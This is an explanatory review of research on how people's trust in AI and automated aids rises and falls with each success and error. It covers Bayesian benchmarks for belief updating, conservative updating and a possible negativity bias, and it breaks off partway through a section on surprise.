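# How trust in AI changes with repeated use and after errors

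## Trust measured again after each answer

People who use an AI system repeatedly see it succeed and fail, and their trust in it changes in response. For example, a programmer who accepts a suggested line of code finds out within minutes whether it runs, and a driver can feel whether the car stays in its lane. Researchers in psychology, human–computer interaction and human factors (the study of how people work with machines) have measured these changes in trust since the early 1990s, first with industrial controllers and now with chatbots.

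Users who trust a system too much can accept wrong answers, and those who trust it too little can reject right ones. A change in trust is not necessarily a mistake, because users whose trust never changed would be stuck with their first impressions. Even a steep drop after an error may be justified, depending on how much the user already knew about the system and how much the error adds to that knowledge.

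### Trust, reliance and accuracy belief

The usual definition of trust comes from a review of automation research. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as an attitude in which the user expects the system to help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. Reliance is the behaviour of accepting the system's output or handing it the task. An accuracy belief, which is narrower than either, is the probability the user assigns to the system's next answer being right.

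Suppose a traveller falls ill abroad and cannot read the label on a box of tablets. Their translation app garbled a menu the night before, but they use it on the label anyway because the pharmacy has closed and nobody else is around. They rely on the app completely, though their trust in it is low. They might still believe it is right about 85% of the time, which would be good enough for a menu but feels too low for a dose. Anyone who only counted how often they opened the app would miss their distrust.

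Lee and See borrowed a chain from social psychology in which beliefs feed an attitude, the attitude feeds an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent that last step. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, or may find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Many studies still don't separate these stages clearly. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation*, a 2026 paper, notes that common questionnaires mix questions about the attitude with ones about the intention.

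### The trial-by-trial experiment

The method goes back to a simulated pasteurisation plant that John Lee and Neville Moray built. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes their 1992 study, in which participants ran two pumps and a heater, each of which they could leave on automatic or control by hand. Over three days, they completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental ones, rating their trust on a 10-point scale after each. A pump failed to respond properly on trials 26 and 40. Trust rose slowly while the pump worked and fell sharply at the two faults. Lee's dissertation from the same line of work, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), found that a fault's effect spread over several trials. It also found that a time-series equation combining trust with operators' confidence in their own manual control accounted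 for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in their use of the automatic controllers. Lee and Moray's 1994 paper reported that operators tended to choose manual control when they were confident in themselves and doubted the machine.

Recent experiments mostly replace the plant with a series of questions. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) is typical. The user sees a case, such as a school science question with two possible answers, and picks an answer unaided. The AI then gives its own answer with a confidence figure. The user makes a final choice, which accepts or rejects the AI's advice if the two disagreed at first. The screen then shows the correct answer and whether the user and the AI were each right. Finally, the user rates from 0 to 10 how much they trust the AI to help with the task. The process repeats for thirty cases in all. The AI in such studies is usually simulated.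 The researchers decide in advance which of its answers will be wrong, so they know exactly what evidence each person has seen.

Other studies vary these steps. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) dropped the unaided first answer and asked people on each trial whether they wanted to answer themselves or let the AI do it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) gave each person five conversations with a language model and recorded whether they changed their answers afterwards. People learned to follow an accurate assistant more than an inaccurate one only in versions of the experiment that showed them the correct answer after each conversation. Results from this design therefore depend heavily on showing people the correct answer, and they apply most safely to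 tasks where users find out whether the AI was right.

What the repeated rating buys is a curve for each person. Yang and colleagues had 75 people do 40 trials of picking out pictures they had seen before, with an automated aid, and mark their trust on a sliding scale that the researchers converted to 0–100. They then subtracted each rating from the one after it:

trust adjustment on trial *i* = trust after trial *i* − trust after trial *i* − 1

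That gives 39 adjustments per person, nearly 3,000 in all, and the researchers can match each one to what the aid had just done. An update is the change in trust from just before an observed outcome to just after it. A single score doesn't show these updates. Two users may both score 60 when one has just risen from 40 and the other has just fallen from 90, and there is little reason to expect the same from them tomorrow.

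(Forty ratings give 39 adjustments because the first has nothing before it. That is a pity, since a newcomer has the most to learn from the first answer. Biswas and colleagues avoided the loss by asking for a belief before each task began.)

### What each measure can miss

*Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) sorts measures of trust into self-report, behaviour and physiology. Five measures matter most for tracking trust from one answer to the next.

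The quickest measure is a single rating. In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) put 40 people in a driving simulator and asked them aloud, eight times per 15-minute drive, how much they trusted the system at that moment, from 1 to 7. A twelve-item questionnaire would be impractical to repeat that often. But a single rating is imprecise and doesn't show why trust changed. Probability theory also provides no standard for how far a 6 out of 7 should fall after one swerve.

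Researchers can check a probability report against the AI's real accuracy or against what Bayes' rule prescribes. Biswas and colleagues, for example, asked people how likely the AI was to be right on the next trial, from 0 to 100. Such a report leaves out the stakes, as the traveller's 85% did. A bigger problem is that people often don't move the slider. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed the same data, 240 people and 7,200 trials, and found that 67.3% of the reports did not change at all after feedback. About another 9% changed by less than five points. Some of those people may have learned nothing. Others may have shifted their estimate from 70 to 72 and not bothered to move the slider, or rounded to the nearest ten, or grown tired of the question. Researchers can't tell these cases apart from the data, so an unchanged report is weak evidence that the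 person's belief stayed the same.

Money gives people a reason to report small changes in trust. An experimenter can let users bet on the system's next answer, or ask what they would pay to see it. But bets and prices reflect more than how accurate users think the system is. A cautious person who trusts the system may bet as little as someone who doubts it. A price also depends on whether the user needs help, and somebody who already knows the answer should pay nothing even for a perfect adviser.

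Designers usually care most about whether users accept advice, and measuring acceptance requires no introspection. But the measure is coarse. Each trial yields only a yes or a no, and it yields almost nothing when the user and the system agreed from the start, which is why Srinivasan and Thomason left such trials out of their analysis. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* raises a more basic objection, that people can make the same decision to rely on a system whether or not they find it trustworthy. The traveller with the tablets, for example, relied on the system without finding it trustworthy.

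Gaze can be recorded continuously without interrupting anyone. Ebinger and colleagues let drivers watch YouTube on a tablet while the car drove itself, and used eye-tracking glasses to record how long they looked at the video and the road. This measure assumes that people check what they distrust, and Lee's plant operators did monitor untrusted controllers more often. But people also look at the road because it is raining or because the video is dull. Studies disagree on whether gaze follows reported trust. *Trust in automated vehicles*, a review of measures for that field, cites work that found a strong relationship, while Ebinger and colleagues list several studies that found a correlation and others that found none. In their own simulator, trust took several ratings to recover after a failure, while monitoring fell about as quickly as it had risen. With about 20 drivers in that comparison,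 they could not tell whether attitude and behaviour had really diverged.

Trust ratings and behaviour tend to rise and fall together, but *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* reports that the strength of this link varies widely. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* describes one case in which self-report and behaviour agreed closely. In another, people answered comprehension questions with a chatbot's help, and the gap between the two measures was so large that the researchers named it the "trust reliance paradox". An error may therefore lower reported trust by ten points without reducing use at all, so a result found with one measure needs checking before anyone applies it to another.

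The timing of a question about trust can matter as much as its wording. Ebinger and colleagues describe two earlier studies of whether early or late failures do more damage. In one, people filled out a questionnaire at the end, and late failures came out worse. The other added up ratings taken along the way, and early failures came out worse. An invented example shows how identical reactions can produce both results. Suppose trust starts at 8, falls to 4 at a failure, and then regains one point per rating until it returns to 8. Over ten ratings, a user who meets the failure just before the third averages 7.0 and finishes at 8. A user who meets it just before the ninth averages 7.3 and finishes at 5. The early failure looks worse by the average and the late one looks worse by the final rating, even though both users lost four points and recovered at the same speed. The second user is still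 recovering at the final rating, and the average leaves out the recovery that would have come after the session. Only the ratings just before and after the failure show that both users lost the same amount of trust.

### The loop between trust and use

Trust affects whether people use a system, and they get most of their evidence about it from using it. Lee and See described this as a closed loop. An operator who distrusts a pump controller runs the pump by hand, never sees the controller working well, and so has no grounds for trusting it more. A colleague who started out slightly more trusting leaves it on, watches it work and trusts it further. A small difference in initial trust can therefore grow into a large one. The loop also continues when trust is already high, because people watch a trusted machine less, miss its occasional faults and keep trusting it more.

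Trust and use affect each other more strongly when people can learn about a machine only by using it. An operator can ignore the suggestions of a system that highlights targets on a screen and still see whether they were good, but can learn nothing about a pump controller while it is switched off. Most chatbots are more like the pump controller, since they produce answers only for people who ask.

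In the standard experiment, researchers deliberately show users the correct answer whether or not they followed the recommendation, so even someone who rejects every recommendation sees how good the recommendations were. Trusting and distrusting users therefore get the same evidence, which researchers need to compare how their trust changes. Outside the laboratory, feedback is often selective, meaning that users learn whether the system was right only when they used it.

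Srinivasan and Thomason tested whether users' trust in an AI predicts how they use its next answer. Thirty people answered science questions with an assistant whose stated confidence matched its accuracy, another thirty did so with an overconfident assistant, and twenty medical doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms. The researchers looked only at cases where the user's first answer differed from the AI's, grouped them by the trust rating the user gave after the previous problem, and calculated how often users in each group switched to the AI's answer. The correlation between trust and switching was between 0.80 and 0.95 in all three settings. Users with higher trust accepted more of the bad advice as well as more of the good. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses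 when their trust was low, compared with 40% when it was higher.

The correlation of 0.95 describes at most eleven averages, one for each point on the scale. Averaging removes most of the noise in individual choices, so a correlation this high is less surprising than it would be for single decisions. The method also pools people, so part of the pattern may come from trusting users who nearly always switch and sceptics who seldom do, rather than from individual users switching less after their own trust has dropped. When Srinivasan and Thomason tried the reverse inference, estimating a user's trust from features of the interaction alone, they could not accurately identify moments of high and low trust.

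Biswas and colleagues provide a second check using individual decisions. A person's reported belief about the AI's accuracy before a trial predicted whether they handed that trial to the AI, after controlling for the task, the trial number and the order of tasks. This result also mixes differences between people with changes within them. Neither study assigned trust at random, so something else could be increasing both trust and reliance on the AI. For instance, a user who knows little science has good reason both to rate the AI highly and to switch to its answer.

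## How far one success or failure should move a belief, and how far it does

A user who thinks an assistant is right 90% of the time should lower that estimate after seeing it make an error. How much depends on where the estimate came from. One more answer should barely change it if the user has already checked a thousand, but should change it a lot if the user got the 90% from an advertisement. Bayes' rule, the rule in probability theory for revising a belief when evidence arrives, gives the size of the change. When a user's expectations are high, an error should lower the estimate far more than a correct answer raises it.

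### Counting imagined successes and failures

The user does not know the assistant's true accuracy, *p*, but finds some values more plausible than others. Under Bayes' rule, they should multiply the plausibility of each value by the probability it gave to what they just saw. That probability is *p* for a correct answer and 1 − *p* for a wrong one. The arithmetic is simplest when the starting belief is a Beta distribution, in which the plausibility of each value is proportional to

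p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1)

Multiplying this by *p* raises the first exponent by one, and multiplying it by 1 − *p* raises the second. So a success adds one to *a*, a failure adds one to *b*, and nothing else changes. The two numbers act like counts of successes and failures that the user imagines having already seen. The user should expect the next answer to be right with probability *a*/(*a* + *b*), the mean of the distribution. Statisticians call this the Beta–Bernoulli model, after the Beta distribution and the Bernoulli trial, a single event that either succeeds or fails.

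A user who starts with nine imagined successes and one imagined failure has a belief of 9/10, or 0.900. A correct answer raises it to 10/11, or 0.909, while a wrong answer lowers it to 9/11, or 0.818, a change nine times as large. After the wrong answer, the user needs nine correct answers in a row to return to 0.900 (18/20).

The general formulas show where the nine comes from. If the belief is *m* and the imagined observations number *n* in total, then

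rise after a success = (1 − m)/(n + 1)

fall after a failure = m/(n + 1)

The rise after a success and the fall after a failure are equal when the belief is 0.5. The fall is larger when the belief is above 0.5, and the rise is larger when it is below. A user who expects an assistant to be right 30% of the time should therefore adjust that expectation more after a correct answer than after a wrong one.

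The total *n* = *a* + *b* is the prior strength, meaning how many past observations the starting belief is worth. It sets the size of both steps but not the ratio between them:

| Imagined successes and failures | Belief | After a success | After a failure | Successes needed to undo one failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 0.500 | 0.545 | 0.455 | 1 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.900 | 0.950 | 0.450 | 9 |
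| 9 and 1 | 0.900 | 0.909 | 0.818 | 9 |
| 90 and 10 | 0.900 | 0.901 | 0.891 | 9 |

Three people who each think an AI has a 90% chance of being right can rationally lower that estimate by 45, 8 or 1 percentage points after the same error. All three need nine successes to return to 90%, because the number needed is *a* divided by *b*. Someone who started at 99% would need ninety-nine successes to return to 99%.

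So a rational user with high expectations would show a large drop in belief after an error and a slow return. This doesn't make the belief sink over time if the assistant really is right nine times in ten, because the frequent small rises and occasional large falls cancel out on average. A researcher who finds that an error lowers belief nine times as much as a success raises it can therefore conclude very little about bias without also knowing what people believed beforehand.

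### What the calculation takes for granted

The model weights every outcome equally, though a mistake on an easy question may reveal more about a system than a mistake on a hard one.

It also assumes that the system's accuracy stays the same. If that is true, the order of the outcomes is irrelevant. Starting from nine and one, a user who sees one failure and nine successes should finish at 0.900 whether the failure came first or last. (The fall itself would be 8.2 points in the first case and 4.7 in the second, because by then more evidence stands behind the belief.)

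Developers do change their systems, however, and evidence about last year's version is a weaker guide to this year's. A user who suspects a change should therefore give old evidence less weight. One simple way is to shrink both counts by a tenth before adding each new outcome. For the user with counts of nine and one, the total then stays at ten however many outcomes they add. An error lowers their belief from 0.900 to 0.810, a slightly bigger fall than before, and six successes bring it back to 0.899. Their belief never settles completely, which is appropriate when the system may keep changing.

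People do seem to give recent outcomes extra weight. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed three experiments in which students classified ships with an automated aid and, after each answer, estimated the chance that the aid's next one would be right. In seven of the eight groups, the aid's reliability shifted without warning. The researchers fitted eight models to each student's estimates, including a simple count like the one above. Among students whose estimates clearly fit one model best, that model was the simple count for between 0% and 9%, depending on the group, and for only 4% in the group whose aid stayed at 75% reliability throughout. Nobody had told the students in that group that the aid was stable, so it is hard to fault them for giving its latest answers some extra weight.

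Finally, the user has to see whether each answer was right. Suppose an assistant is right 80% of the time and its user overlooks half of its errors, counting them as successes. The assistant will look 90% accurate to that user, who may update perfectly and still end up wrong. Anyone who compared the user's belief with the true record would mistake this problem with the evidence for a problem with the user's reasoning.

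### Using a system less without believing less in it

The calculation covers only beliefs about accuracy. Whether to use the system also depends on how much harm errors do. Suppose an assistant saves a programmer ten minutes when its code works and adds an hour of debugging when it doesn't. At a 90% chance of success, the programmer saves an average of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 3 minutes per task, so the assistant is worth using. A colleague then mentions that these bugs usually take two hours to find. The average becomes 9 − 12 = −3 minutes, and the programmer should stop using the assistant, though they have seen no new answers and still believe it is right 90% of the time.

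Small changes in belief can also have large effects on use. With hour-long bugs, the programmer breaks even at an accuracy of about 86%, so one ordinary failure, which lowers the belief from 90% to 82%, is enough to make the programmer stop using the assistant. An observer who looked only at usage would see the programmer abandon the assistant after one error and might well call it an overreaction.

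Whether people use an AI also depends on their confidence in their own ability. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, ten extra points of self-confidence were associated with about 14% lower odds of delegating a trial to the AI, and ten extra points of belief in the AI with about 21% higher odds. Someone who gets better at a task may therefore use an AI less without losing trust in it.

### Updates at about half the prescribed size

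The same experiment is one of the few to compare people's reactions to an AI's successes and failures with a benchmark fitted to their own starting beliefs. The 240 participants, all US adults, worked with what they believed was a single assistant to judge whether sentences were grammatical, plan a day's travel and answer questions about pictures. The researchers scripted the assistant's answers to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. Each task had ten trials, with the errors in random positions, and the order of the tasks varied between participants. After each trial, participants saw the correct answer and gave a new estimate of how likely the AI was to be right on the next one.

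To calculate how far Bayes' rule would move each person's belief, Biswas and colleagues needed the strength of that person's prior. People can't report this directly, so the researchers inferred it from hypothetical outcomes. Before each task, participants gave their starting belief that the AI's next answer would be correct. They then estimated the AI's chances on the answer after that, once supposing the next answer was correct and once supposing it was incorrect. In the Beta–Bernoulli model, the gap between these two estimates equals 1/(n + 1), where n is the prior strength, so a small gap means a strong prior. For example, someone who starts at 70% and expects to move to 73% after a success or 63% after a failure has a gap of ten percentage points, or 0.1, which gives a prior strength of nine.

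The researchers then compared each actual change in belief with the change the model prescribed. A slope of 1 would mean that people moved as far as they should, and a slope of 0 that they ignored the evidence. The slope was 0.52, so when the model prescribed a fall of eight points, reports fell by about four on average. Moving in the direction of the evidence but less far than Bayes' rule prescribes is called conservative updating. Psychologists have found it since the 1960s in experiments that didn't involve AI.

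On the grammar task, our participant who starts at 70 with a prior strength of nine and sees three correct answers in ten should finish at (6.3 + 3)/19, or 49. At half speed, they would finish at about 60. Even the perfect learner ends up well above the AI's true accuracy of 30%, because ten trials are too few to outweigh a prior worth nine. A gap between belief and true accuracy at the end of a short study therefore doesn't prove conservatism.

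The half-rate result depends on those hypothetical questions, and many people answered them incoherently, for example by expecting to think more of the AI after an error. The strictest rule for excluding such answers left only 3,430 of the 7,200 updates. Looser rules, some of which filled the gaps with an assumed prior strength of 5, 10 or 20, gave slopes of 0.47 to 0.49, so the figure doesn't depend on who was excluded. A harder problem is that the benchmark relies on people's forecasts of their own reactions. If they exaggerate how much a single error would change their belief, the estimate of their prior strength will be too low and the prescribed updates too large, so a sensible learner will seem to update too slowly. Starting beliefs in the second and third tasks partly carried over from the task before, although this affects people's starting points more than how fast they updated.

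### Reports that did not move

About two-thirds of the reports in this experiment did not move at all, so a slope of one half does not mean that people moved half as far as the benchmark every time. In their August 2026 reanalysis, Biswas and colleagues recalculated the slope while removing these flat reports in stages. The slope was 0.494 for all the reports they could compare with the benchmark. It rose to 0.682 without the ten-trial runs that a flat line described best, and to 0.719 in runs with at least two changes. It was 0.949 among only the reports that moved, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.831 to 1.081, which includes the perfect score of 1.

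The last figure includes only trials on which the reported belief changed, so it can't show that people update almost perfectly when they update at all. Imagine someone whose belief moves half as far as Bayes' rule prescribes, and who rounds to the nearest ten when reporting it. If the rule prescribes a fall of eight points on each of two trials, their belief goes from 70 to 66 and then to 62, but they report 70, 70 and 60. Rounding hides the first change and adds it to the second, so an analyst who keeps only the trial on which the report changed will find a ten-point fall where the rule prescribed eight, and will wrongly conclude that this person overreacts slightly.

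A quite different population, in which some people ignored most outcomes and reacted fully to the rest, would also have a low average and a slope close to 1 among the reports that moved. So the slope of 0.949 describes only those reports, and the rate at which anyone learned remains unknown, as Biswas and colleagues point out.

If people had moved the slider on an arbitrary third of trials, a slope of 0.949 on those trials would have given an overall slope of only about 0.31. The actual overall slope is higher, probably because people moved the slider more often when the outcome was further from what they had expected. They also moved it slightly more often at the start, on about 37% of the first three trials of a task and around 30% of the later ones. Both patterns could arise if people reported a change only when it seemed big enough to be worth reporting, since a Bayesian's steps shrink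 as evidence builds up. They could also arise if people paid attention only to surprises or were getting bored.

One explanation does look unlikely, namely that the people who never moved had nothing to learn. Some participants gave flat reports on all 30 trials. The outcomes they saw were as far from their stated beliefs as everyone else's were. They began each task about 30 points away from the AI's true accuracy and finished just as far away, while the others closed the gap to 21 points. (A flat line was also the most frequent winner when the researchers fitted 18 models to each person's reports.)

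Experimenters can test whether people's beliefs change while their reported estimates stay the same by making the slider easier to move. Forsgren, Juslin and van den Berg (2024) did this in *Further perceptions of probability*, using a task that involved no AI. Sixty people watched a computer draw rings from a box 2,000 times and estimated after each draw what share of the rings were blue. The true share slowly rose and fell. Half of the participants could repeat their last estimate with one click, but to change it they had to move the cursor to the slider, drag it and go back to click. For the other half, the slider followed the mouse.

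Among people who knew nothing about how the box behaved, those with the awkward slider went an average of 39.6 draws between changes, and those with the easy slider went 7.9. Two people who went 126 and 195 draws between changes pull up the first average. Among people told that the contents might change, the averages were 10.1 and 5.0. The rings gave people equal reason to change their minds in both versions. If the slider didn't affect people's beliefs, a large part of the flatness must have come from the effort of reporting. But the slider may have affected them, since Forsgren and colleagues suggest that some participants took the awkward one as a hint that they would seldom need it.

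In the ship-classification experiments, the slider started at 50 on every trial, so repeating an earlier estimate also took some effort. Even so, in the comparison by Strickland and colleagues, a model with no learning best described between 7% and 47% of the clearly classified students, depending on the group. The highest share came from a group whose aid got only slightly worse, and only for a while, which left little to learn. Still, it is hard to attribute all of these results to reluctance to move a slider, so some of the flat reports in the AI experiment probably reflect beliefs that did not change.

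### When people move too far

People can move their beliefs too far when the evidence is weak, so conservative updating is not a general law. A survey of the standard laboratory experiments on belief covered about 500 experimental conditions, and every condition with a single two-way clue used a fairly strong one. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, tested weaker clues. They showed 500 people one card from either a green deck, which had more spades, or a purple deck, which had more diamonds, and asked how likely it was that the card came from each. People adjusted their estimates too little when the decks were very different and too much when the decks were nearly the same, treating the weakest clues as about twice as strong as they were. Basketball fans judging the score of an imaginary game also made too much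 of a basket in the first quarter and too little of one in the fourth.

Augenblick and colleagues propose that people can tell which way a clue points but are unsure how strong it is, so they treat every clue as closer to moderate strength than it is. This would lead people to overreact to weak clues and underreact to strong ones. Augenblick and colleagues put the crossover at a clue that should move a belief from 50% to about 64%.

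Suppose a user thinks an assistant is equally likely to be right 90% of the time or 80% of the time. A correct answer is weak evidence, since both kinds of assistant are usually right, and should raise the chance that the figure is 90% only from 50% to 53%. An error is fairly strong evidence and should raise the chance that the figure is 80% from 50% to 67%. If people treat an AI's answers as they treated the cards, they should make too much of its successes and slightly too little of its failures. Critics of AI users tend to assume the opposite. But nobody in those studies was judging an AI, and a wrong answer that wastes someone's time may get more attention than a playing card.

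## Whether failures move trust more than successes

In experiments where people rate their trust after each answer, an error usually lowers the rating by more than a correct answer raises it. This difference in average size is the raw asymmetry. It can be rational, because someone with high expectations should adjust their trust more after an error. The excess asymmetry is what remains after subtracting the asymmetry a rational learner with the same starting belief would show, and only that part is evidence of bias.

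Suppose a group of people all think an assistant is right 80% of the time, with a prior strength of nine. Those who then see a correct answer raise their estimate to 82%, and those who see an error lower theirs to 72%. The error moved estimates four times as far as the correct answer did, a raw asymmetry of six percentage points. Bayes' rule prescribes exactly these changes, so the excess asymmetry is zero. If the people who saw the error had lowered their estimate to 69% instead, the excess would be three points.

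Subtracting the benchmark asymmetry from the raw one can mislead when people update too little in general, as they did on average in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues. At half the prescribed rate, our hundred people would rise by one point instead of two and fall by four instead of eight. Their raw asymmetry would be three points and the benchmark six. The difference of minus three would make them look lenient towards the assistant, although they had discounted both kinds of evidence equally. It is safer to compare each movement with its own prescribed size and check whether people fall short by the same proportion in both directions.

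### Ratings after each success and failure

The most detailed evidence for a raw asymmetry comes from the picture-recognition experiment by Yang and colleagues. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and participants knew only that it was imperfect. The researchers sorted the trials by whether the participant's unaided answer, the aid's advice and the participant's final answer were each right.

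| User's own answer | Aid's advice | Final answer | Average change in trust (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

(The two missing combinations hardly ever occurred, since the user would have had to drop an answer that the aid had just agreed with.)

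The fairest comparisons are between rows that differ only in the aid's advice. When users were right both before and after the advice, a wrong recommendation lowered trust by 3.7 points and a right one raised it by 1.2. When users were wrong both times, a wrong recommendation lowered trust by 4.2 points and a right one raised it by 1.6. So an error moved trust about three times as far as a correct answer, even when it did not harm the user's result.

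Yang and colleagues summarise one earlier experiment, by Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), that gave people about 20 successes and only one or two failures in a simulated multitasking job. Trust dropped steeply after the failures. Manzey and colleagues proposed two feedback loops, one in which good experiences build trust and one in which bad experiences reduce it. But their participants rated trust only five times, so a typical rating covered several successes. Yang and colleagues could measure the effect of a single success, and they found that failures moved trust more than successes did, even with as many as 12 failures in 40 trials.

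Experiments with reliable systems will almost always find that, on average, a single failure lowers trust more than a single success raises it. If an aid is right on 32 of 40 trials and a user's trust ends where it began, the 32 rises must add up to the same total as the 8 falls, so the average fall must be four times the average rise. This is true on any trust scale and however well the user reasons. With 20 successes and one failure, the ratio would have to be 20. If trust instead moved two points after every success or failure, it would rise 48 points over the 40 trials and soon reach the top of the scale. A ratio of about three is therefore not large for aids that were right around 80% of the time.

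In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025) recorded much larger changes in trust with a physical robot. Thirty university students built a small wall of foam bricks while a four-legged robot fetched the missing pieces. In a separate task, the robot counted the bricks left in storage. On the delivery task, average trust was 65.3 out of 100 after participants had read about the robot. It rose 11.2 points to 76.5 after the robot succeeded, then fell 19.5 points to 57.0 after it failed. On the counting task, trust was 74.2 after the success and 54.1 after the failure.

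Most of the delivery result can be explained without a bias against failure, although the figures look like strong evidence of one. If the ratings were beliefs about accuracy, an unbiased learner who went from 65.3 to 76.5 after one success would have a prior worth about two observations, and should then fall 18.7 points after a failure. Trust actually fell 19.5 points. For the counting task, the same calculation, starting from the delivery task's final rating of 65.2, gives a fall of about 15 points, and trust fell by 20. Failure may therefore have had some extra effect in the counting task, though by then many participants were watching the same robot fail for the second time. Trust ratings are also not quite probabilities, and averages can hide large differences in how people reacted.

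Another problem is that, in the sequence Naderi and colleagues report, the robot succeeds before it fails in each task, although they randomised which task came first and mention counterbalancing the position of the failure. The success had therefore already raised trust before the failure. The robot also showed a glad face and gave a short confirmation after each success, which may itself have raised trust scores. If so, the true asymmetry is larger than the measured one.

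How far trust fell also depended on the question asked. Agreement that the robot met the needs of the task dropped from 86 to 41 after the failed delivery, while ratings of its friendliness and communication fell much less. A questionnaire with more questions about competence would have shown a larger average fall after the same failure.

### Harm done and help given

Users of the picture aid lost more trust when its error led them from a right answer to a wrong one. Their trust fell by 5.0 points, compared with 3.7 points for users who kept the right answer, even though the aid had made the same mistake in both cases. Yang and colleagues call this outcome bias, a tendency to judge a decision by its result, and consider it irrational.

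That verdict may be too harsh. Users were not randomly assigned to follow or ignore the advice, and those who followed it probably trusted the aid more to begin with, so their trust had further to fall. Trust also covers whether a system helps people reach their goals, and an aid harms people when its advice leads them to abandon a right answer. The extra 1.3 points would be harder to justify as a change in how accurate users believe the aid is, since the final result gives no further evidence of how often it is right.

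Good outcomes had no comparable effect. Correct advice raised trust by 1.9 points when the user took it and by 1.6 when the user ignored it and got the answer wrong, a difference that could easily be chance. Yang and colleagues suggest that users whom the aid had saved from an error played down its contribution to protect their self-esteem, but a difference this small may not need an explanation.

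Right advice raised trust by 1.9 points when it corrected a user's mistake and by 1.2 when the user had already chosen the right picture. Yang and colleagues call this a contrast effect, because users seem to judge the aid partly by comparison with themselves. The corresponding result for errors was weaker. Users who had been right alone and ended up wrong lost 5.0 points of trust, against 4.2 for those who had been wrong from the start, and the difference was just short of statistical significance. A sensible learner might also show a contrast effect, because a pair of pictures the user got wrong was probably a hard one, and a right answer on a hard pair is better evidence of skill.

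The raw asymmetry therefore depends on how good the user is at the task. Among people who follow the aid every time, those who would have been right alone gain 1.2 points of trust from its successes and lose 5.0 from its failures, more than four times as much. Those who would have been wrong alone gain 1.9 and lose 4.2, about twice as much. An experiment with experts could find twice the asymmetry of one with novices, even if both groups gave errors the same weight.

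### The case for a negativity bias

Researchers often describe these results as a negativity bias. Some of them, including Yang and colleagues, use the phrase for the larger fall itself. As an explanation it makes a stronger claim, that people give failures more weight than failures deserve. The argument for that claim needs four premises:

1. Trust falls further after a failure than it rises after a success.
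2. A rational learner would move equally far in both directions.
3. Nothing besides being failures makes the failures in these experiments stand out.
4. The rating scale can show a rise as fully as it shows a fall.

The ratings above support the premise that trust falls more after failures than it rises after successes. Each of the other premises has a rival explanation that doesn't require a bias.

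Failures and successes won't move trust equally if people expect the system to succeed, because its failures then surprise them more. In *Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations*, Cooper, Lim and colleagues (2025) asked a large online group to detect deepfakes (convincing AI-made forgeries) with advice from an AI. In their computational model, people's willingness to agree with the AI changed with their trust in it, which depended on how capable they expected it to be. This supports the idea that people judge outcomes against expectations, but it doesn't settle whether a pleasant surprise changes trust as much as an unpleasant one of the same size.

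Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, measured surprise more directly. Their 218 participants read the CVs of six job applicants alongside an algorithm's scores for suitability. Three of the scores were accurate and three were 40% too low. The inaccurate scores reduced trust, but once the researchers accounted for how far each output had violated participants' expectations, accuracy had no remaining effect on trust. This is consistent with surprise causing the loss of trust. But participants reported both their surprise and their trust, so a general feeling that something was off could have raised their reported surprise and lowered their reported trust. The researchers had also originally planned to test whether perceived competence linked accuracy to trust, and changed the model while writing the paper. All the violations they studied were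 disappointments, so they could not compare good surprises with bad ones.

High expectations don't seem to fully explain how much trust people lose after a failure, since enthusiasts don't appear to lose the most. Biswas and colleagues found that participants who were generally inclined to trust automation gave higher estimates of the AI's accuracy before seeing any answers, as did those who scored higher on AI literacy. Yang and colleagues found no sign that this inclination affected how much trust changed. In the robot experiment, the five participants with the most favourable attitudes to robots lost only a little trust when the robot failed, and the five with the least favourable attitudes lost more. Groups of five are very weak evidence, and the enthusiasts may also have held their beliefs more firmly, which would make their trust change less after both successes and failures.

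Failures may move trust more than successes because they are rarer, and a rare event can attract attention even when people know how often it happens. If so, each failure should have lowered trust more with the 90% aid, which failed four times, than with the 70% aid, which failed twelve times. Yang and colleagues found no significant difference between the aids in how far trust moved, but they chose their sample size to detect large effects and could have missed a moderate one. Users of the less reliable aids finished with less trust, apparently because more failures had added up. Failures were also never common, since even the worst aid was right more often than it was wrong.

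**No room to rise.** Someone whose trust is at 95 out of 100 can show a rise of only five points but a fall of 95. After 40 trials, trust in the 90% aid averaged 82, and some users must have been close to the top. Trust in the 70% aid averaged 57, which left plenty of room. If the ceiling had produced the whole asymmetry, rises should have been clearly larger with the 70% aid, and again Yang and colleagues found no significant difference. The ceiling probably makes the asymmetry larger among very trusting users without creating it. (Probabilities have a ceiling too, but a rational learner's steps shrink on the way up to it, so the benchmark already allows for that.)

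### Equally surprising successes and failures

In their reanalysis, Biswas and colleagues tried to control for surprise when comparing failures with successes. For each trial, they calculated surprise as the gap between the outcome and the person's prior belief. If someone thought the AI was 80% likely to be right, an error was a surprise of 0.8 and a correct answer was a surprise of 0.2. The data included surprising successes as well as surprising failures because the assistant was usually wrong on one of the three tasks.

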